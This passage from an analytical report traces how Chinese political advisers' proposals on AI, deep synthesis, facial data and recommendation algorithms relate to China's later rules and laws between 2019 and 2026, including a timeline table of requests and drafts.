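In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on ethics in science and technology. SenseTime described them as China's first guiding document on the subject. The opinions set five requirements: put ethics first, follow the law, govern with agility, start from China's conditions, and cooperate openly with other countries. The last two resemble Wang's conclusions and the members' request for international cooperation. But the opinions covered science as a whole, and the leadership had approved a plan for a national science ethics committee in July 2019, before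 the consultation.

The rules on deep synthesis are the closest match to members' December 2020 request for a law on speech synthesis. Deep synthesis, which includes speech synthesis, is the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft in January 2022. It issued the final rules with two ministries on November 25, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect in January 2023.

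These rules were binding and required providers to review users' requests and the results, put a digital watermark on generated content, and add a visible label where content might mislead the public. If a tool could alter a person's face or voice, the provider had to remind users to get that person's consent. The rules also banned fake news and required content to follow the "correct political direction", so they helped the state control information as well as protecting individuals.

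Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces the rules to February 2019, when an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a television series. The clip spread widely and caused a public argument about AI and people's rights to their own image. Within two months, legislators had proposed a ban in the civil code on such forgeries, then called deepfakes. The CAC asked an industry alliance to study them. In November 2019, after a face-swapping app became popular, the CAC required labels on false audio and video made with deep learning.

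Regulators had begun to restrict synthetic speech 13 months before the December 2020 consultation. In the same month as the consultation, the Party's Central Committee included deepfakes in its outline of legal work for the next five years. Sheehan regards the inclusion as a success for the CAC, which had made itself the main regulator of the subject. The members' request and the later rules may both have come from the same public concern and official agenda.

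Sheehan found a clearer trace of influence from Tencent. In May 2020 the company's research institute published a report that argued "deepfake" stigmatized the technology and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral term. Chinese state media had never used the term, and the CAC adopted it in its 2022 draft, but Sheehan could not establish how it reached the people who wrote the rules. No similarly distinctive word or provision connects the rules to the CPPCC consultation.

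Members waited much longer for national legislation on autonomous driving. The draft road traffic safety law reached the legislature more than five and a half years after they asked for it.

### A general AI law in 2026

China still has no general AI law. One of the minor parties in the CPPCC asked for one in 2021, but the State Council did not announce that it would work on a draft until 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) noted. The government planned to submit a draft to the NPC Standing Committee in 2024, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). In its 2025 plan, it promised only to "promote the legislative work for AI development".

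NPC deputies also pressed for an AI law. Changhao, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, found no meaningful news of progress in the legislature's year-end reports. Meanwhile, in 2025, lawmakers considered adding AI safety and ethics to the existing cybersecurity law, Singh reported in Business Standard.

The government's plans for AI legislation became more definite in 2026. According to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026), the head of the NPC Standing Committee, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation in March. In May the State Council said it would speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. Zhang, in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, called this the first confirmation that China was drawing up such a law. The State Council also planned better laws on data, computing power, algorithms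 and the main uses of AI.

Scholars continued to argue about Wei's point. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), two legal scholars defended China's practice of regulating particular sectors first and passing a comprehensive law when conditions allow. They argued that narrow rules fit different risks more precisely, and that local laws, court cases and pilot programmes provide experience for a national law. Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中国人工智能立法*, warned against letting anxiety about risk drive the law. He listed common fears, including that AI might come to dominate humans, a possibility Li had ruled out in 2019.

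Sun, a law professor at Zhejiang University, argued that many AI systems are capable but have poor judgement, and that the danger depends on the task. He proposed stricter requirements for medicine, driving and the courts than for media and industry. Unlike Wei, Sun wanted legislators to write a general law now and vary its requirements by use and the maturity of the technology.

China has moved faster on international rules, which Li and the members at the consultation had both requested. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that China released the plan in July 2026 under the guidance of the industry ministry and other bodies. On November 6 the NPC Standing Committee ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It passed several laws at the same meeting, according to Xinhua's *Roundup*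 (2026), but none on AI. Three days earlier Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, had again promised to speed up a comprehensive AI law, Caixin (2026) reported, but he gave no date for a draft.

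## Facial data and algorithms: proposals from 2020 to 2022

In December 2020, CPPCC members wanted a law covering uses of AI that included face recognition. At the annual session that May, Tan Jianfeng, who worked in network security and headed the industry's association in Shanghai, had called for protection of biometric data such as face images, fingerprints and DNA. He raised the subject again in 2021 and 2022, but by then he wanted the state itself to collect the data.

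### Why a leaked face is a lasting risk

Tan called biometric data "unique and non-renewable" and said a leak would do irreversible harm to privacy, according to Global Times' *NPC deputies call for stronger protection of personal information* (2021). Unlike a stolen password, a face cannot be replaced. China Daily reported from the September 2020 survey that he also thought a leak could endanger people's property and safety, and national security if "illegal forces" in China or abroad got hold of the data.

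Tan saw no secure way to guarantee that biometric data would not be abused. He warned that if someone collected all kinds of it over an insecure network and stored it in a central database, one attack could harm society as a whole. He also opposed keeping it on cloud platforms because none in the world could offer "100 percent" security. No form of storage meets that standard, but a small risk of theft matters more for biometric data because victims can't replace it.

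Tan also objected to systems that check a person's identity by biometric data alone. If an account also needs a password, a thief with a copy of someone's facial data still can't open it. He advised people to use biometric data as little as possible, and only in low-risk situations.

Anyone can photograph a stranger in the street, so even a perfectly secure database would not stop thieves from obtaining images of people's faces. This weakens the case for relying on secure storage and strengthens Tan's objection to verifying identity by face alone.

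Tan may have had a business interest. Kasnatecks' *National unified management plan for biometric data emerges in China* (2022), a blog post that retells a Chinese newspaper report, describes him as a developer of authentication systems for banks, telecom companies and government agencies. Companies in that business could profit if customers moved away from face-only checks.

Others had asked for legal protection before him. In 2019, Yi Tong, a lawmaker from Beijing, filed a proposal for biometric legislation with the NPC, whose spokesman called a personal data law a priority, according to Biometric Update's *China considering new law to protect biometrics and other personal data*. At a remote CPPCC consultation on personal information on January 10, 2020, some members asked for faster legislation, as China Daily's *CPPCC members call for efforts on protection of personal information* (2020)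 reported. CSIS's *Coming into Focus* (2020) reports that by that spring the legislature was already drafting a data privacy law with a stronger focus on biometrics.

### Who owns the data

The survey group also discussed who should own data about people. Chen Zhimin, a deputy chairman of the CPPCC's Committee on Social and Legal Affairs, said that sovereignty over unique data such as faces belonged to the state and that companies could use the data. He complained that, in practice, whoever collected the data monopolized it. He called the amount of data being sold illegally "horrible". Another member, Wang Pengfei, said that companies could not be left to settle the key questions about data.

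Shen Weixing, the law dean in the group, was more concerned about the industry. He said that unclear ownership of data had become a major institutional obstacle to it, and that legal researchers were ignoring data's new role as a factor of production. DigiChina's *China Wants to Put Data to Work as an Economic Resource* (2022) explains that the State Council formally gave data this role in April 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Shen wanted "equity incentives" for companies that varied by type of risk, as long as the data stayed secure.

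Chen's position would give the state final authority over face data, while Shen's would give companies a clearer claim to the data they collect. China Daily did not report either man proposing that people own their own face data. Ownership alone would not determine how the data may be used, since the law could recognize a company's rights in a collection of face images and still require each person's consent to its use.

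The companies' side of the argument had support elsewhere in the CPPCC. In May 2022 Liu Shijin, a deputy director of its Economic Affairs Committee, said the law should protect companies' rights in the value they add by collecting and processing data, according to *China's political advisors offer suggestions on digital economy* (Sun, 2022).

### Calls for supervision in March 2021

Face recognition had become a public controversy by the 2021 session. CGTN (2021) reported that Guo Bing, a law professor in Hangzhou, sued a safari park in late 2019 after it replaced its entry system with face scans and refused him a refund. Biometric Update's *Chinese lawmakers consider more facial recognition restrictions* cited a Beijing News survey in which more than two-thirds of respondents opposed face recognition at the entrances to housing, and more than half said they had been forced to use the technology.

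Six CPPCC members jointly called for supervision. The six included the researchers Cai Xiaohong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Modern Physics, Ye Youda of a national laboratory for fluid dynamics, and Zhou Yumei of the academy's Institute of Microelectronics. By contrast, technology executives had filed many of the earlier proposals.

Cai said that many institutions collecting face data could not control the risks or keep the data safe, and that regulation had not caught up. The market was growing by an estimated 50 percent a year. Global Times' *Six CPPCC members jointly call for stronger facial recognition supervision in China* (2021) lists the measures they proposed:

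- faster laws on personal information, with rights for people to control their images, delete them and have them forgotten;
- a system for supervising the security of face recognition networks and data;
- heavier penalties for companies that illegally collect, disclose or abuse personal information;
- support for innovation in face recognition.

The last item shows that the six did not want a ban.

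The Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang, one of the minor parties, made a similar request for a crackdown on illegally installed face recognition cameras and repairs to security flaws, according to Global Times' *Law on collection of facial recognition data to be proposed* (2021). Tianjin had already banned private companies from collecting biometric data, and Hangzhou was considering a ban on compulsory face and fingerprint scans at housing compounds, according to Walsh's *Tianjin Bans Private Companies From Collecting Biometric Data* (2020).

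Tan now proposed a national "data bank" for key personal information such as faces and fingerprints. He told a group discussion on March 6 that only the state should collect and control such data, and only where necessary, Xinhua reported. He also wanted strict limits on what internet companies could collect, and early legislation on data from connected cars. According to Kasnatecks, he added in 2022 that people should be able to retrieve their own data from the bank and that officials should strictly audit its use.

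The proposal for a national bank is hard to reconcile with what Tan had said in 2020. The bank would be a central database, and a successful attack on it could expose more people than an attack on any one company. The state might protect the data better than hundreds of companies could, but Tan had also said that no cloud platform was completely secure, and the press accounts don't explain how the bank would avoid that problem.

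### Requests to share more data

Other members wanted data to move more freely. In March 2021 Robin Li complained that each app was an "isolated island" that kept its information for its own registered users. He asked the authorities to run pilot programmes for sharing information between platforms in fields such as news, with security supervision and quality checks, according to Global Times' *Internet giants urge data sharing, security before two sessions* (2021). His company, Baidu, stood to gain, since a search engine is less useful when it can't search the content in other companies' apps.

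Wang Jiguang, a deputy secretary-general of Chongqing's CPPCC, asked for common data standards across manufacturing, which would make it easier to combine data from different companies. China Trade News reported that he also wanted a data security regulation covering collection, storage, processing, transfer, retrieval and analysis. The legislature already had a draft of the Data Security Law, which took effect that September.

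Li's example was news, and readings from factory machines may not identify anyone, so neither request necessarily conflicted with the calls to protect face data. A conflict arises when companies share data about people. Every company that receives a face image holds another copy that thieves could steal. A person who let one company use the image did not necessarily agree to let others have it, and a right to deletion works only if every company with a copy complies.

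Jiang Haoran, the chairman of the financial technology company Hengyin, proposed a state-led platform for public data, with data collected once, used many times and stored permanently. If the platform held personal data, permanent storage would be incompatible with the right to deletion that the six researchers had proposed the same month. Jiang also asked for laws on who could collect and use data, and for what purposes.

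Li and Tan both objected to internet companies keeping data to themselves. Li wanted the companies to share it, while Tan wanted them to collect less.

### Few proposals on algorithms

There is little record of CPPCC proposals on algorithms. A recommendation algorithm uses data about people to choose the content, goods or prices they see. In algorithmic price discrimination, a company uses such data to charge some customers, often existing ones, more than others. No known proposal on either subject by a named CPPCC member predates August 2021, when the government published draft rules.

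In March 2021, Li Daokui, an economist on the CPPCC's Standing Committee, proposed a commission under the State Council to both promote and regulate the digital economy. He argued that the digital economy had long grown in a regulatory vacuum. China Trade News's account of the proposal does not mention algorithms.

Other bodies were more direct. In January 2021 the government-backed China Consumers Association published a 14-point document on algorithms that "bully" consumers. The association was particularly concerned about price discrimination and wanted companies to hand over their algorithms to regulators in disputes, according to Caixin Global's *Pushback Against China Tech Giants Grows With Accusation of Algorithmic ‘Bullying’* (2021). In March, NPC deputies filed a motion to amend the anti-monopoly law that included curbs on data abuse and price discrimination (Tan and Wen, 2021).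 Tan and Wen, who are newspaper commentators, also described a study in which a Fudan University team spent 50,000 yuan on more than 800 taxi-app rides in five cities. The team found that the apps were more likely to match iPhone owners with more expensive types of car.

Delivery workers gained protection largely because of journalists. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu reported that the food delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me set such short delivery times that drivers ran red lights to avoid fines. In July 2021 seven government bodies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" when setting delivery times. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) attributes the government's response to the article, the academic research behind it and the public anger that followed, and does not mention the CPPCC.

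Two CPPCC proposals came after the draft rules. In January 2022, the trade union group in Shanghai's CPPCC asked the National Committee to give gig workers a say in the rules for platform algorithms, according to Trivium China's *Takin’ care of algorithm business* (2022). That March, Xiao Gang, a former head of the securities regulator, called for a system of ethical governance in financial technology. According to China Banking News, he said ethical failures had led to discrimination in financial services.

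### Which came first

The Personal Information Protection Law, China's main law on the subject, had its first reading in October 2020 and passed in August 2021. The table lists the requests alongside this law and the rules on recommendation algorithms.

| Date | Requests | Drafts and final texts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | CPPCC members ask for a faster personal information law | Legislature has already made the law a priority |
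| May 2020 | Tan asks for protection of biometric data | Drafting under way |
| October 2020 | | First reading of the personal information law |
| January 2021 | Consumers association complains of price discrimination | |
| March 2021 | Tan, the six members and a minor party on face data; Li and Wang on data sharing and standards; NPC deputies on price discrimination | |
| August 2021 | | Law gains a clause on unfair prices (17th) and passes (20th); draft algorithm rules (27th) |
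| December 2021 | | Final algorithm rules |
| January 2022 | Shanghai union group on gig workers and algorithms | |
| March 2022 | Tan on the data bank; Xiao on financial technology | Algorithm rules take effect on the 1st |

Only the requests from the first half of 2020 came before the first draft of the law, and the legislature had started work by then. The March 2021 proposals on face data came five months after the draft. They could still have influenced revisions, especially since NPC lawmakers had criticized its face recognition provisions as too vague, according to Caixin Global's *Lawmakers Say China’s Proposed Rules on Facial Recognition Are Too Vague* (2020).

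The clearest late addition concerned prices. Xinhua's *Draft law proposes banning big data-enabled price discrimination* (2021) reported that the third-reading draft barred automated decisions from treating people unfairly in prices and other terms of trade. The consumers association and the NPC deputies had both raised this subject, so the addition is weak evidence for CPPCC influence.

The Cyberspace Administration and three other government departments issued the final algorithm rules, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Platforms must let users switch off personalized recommendations or delete the tags used to describe users. They must also protect the pay and rest time of workers they dispatch, and may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. The departments dropped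 the draft's ban on discriminatory or biased user tags.

The rules set fines of up to 100,000 yuan for some violations, including failure to offer the off switch. They set no fines for breaking the articles on workers and prices, and refer those cases to other laws. They also do not require platforms to consult workers, which the Shanghai union group was asking for.

Consumers have had difficulty using the ban on unfair prices. Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu, two legal scholars at Wuhan University, wrote in *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (2025) that consumers very rarely won such cases. Some companies had adopted the new method of excluding regular customers from sales and discounts.

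### Face recognition after the proposals

In April 2021, a month after the joint call, a national standards committee published a draft standard on face data that companies would not have to follow, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *China Publishes Draft Security Standard on Facial Recognition* (2021). The Supreme People's Court issued binding rules for civil cases about face recognition, which took effect that August, according to Garrigues' *China’s Supreme People’s Court sets rules for facial recognition technology*. The first nationwide draft rules devoted to the technology came in August 2023, more than three years after Tan's first request.

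These proposals were mainly about companies. The draft personal information law allowed the use of data from cameras in public places for public security, and press accounts do not show Tan, the six researchers or the Revolutionary Committee asking for limits on police use. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, saw the same pattern in the draft algorithm rules. He wrote in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) that the rules were not meant to cover government bodies, and that recent legislation avoided giving citizens strong rights against the state.

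No national ministry appears to have published a reply to any of the face recognition proposals. A reply from the Ministry of Public Security would be especially useful, because Wiebrecht found that the police were among the less receptive departments in Hainan.

The nearest record is from Shenzhen, where Liu Bo filed a proposal on data with the city's CPPCC in 2021. He wrote that developers had used machine learning to turn photographs from the national identity card database into a face recognition platform. He asked the city to use its lawmaking powers to control what apps collect. The city government assigned the proposal to its data and industry departments.
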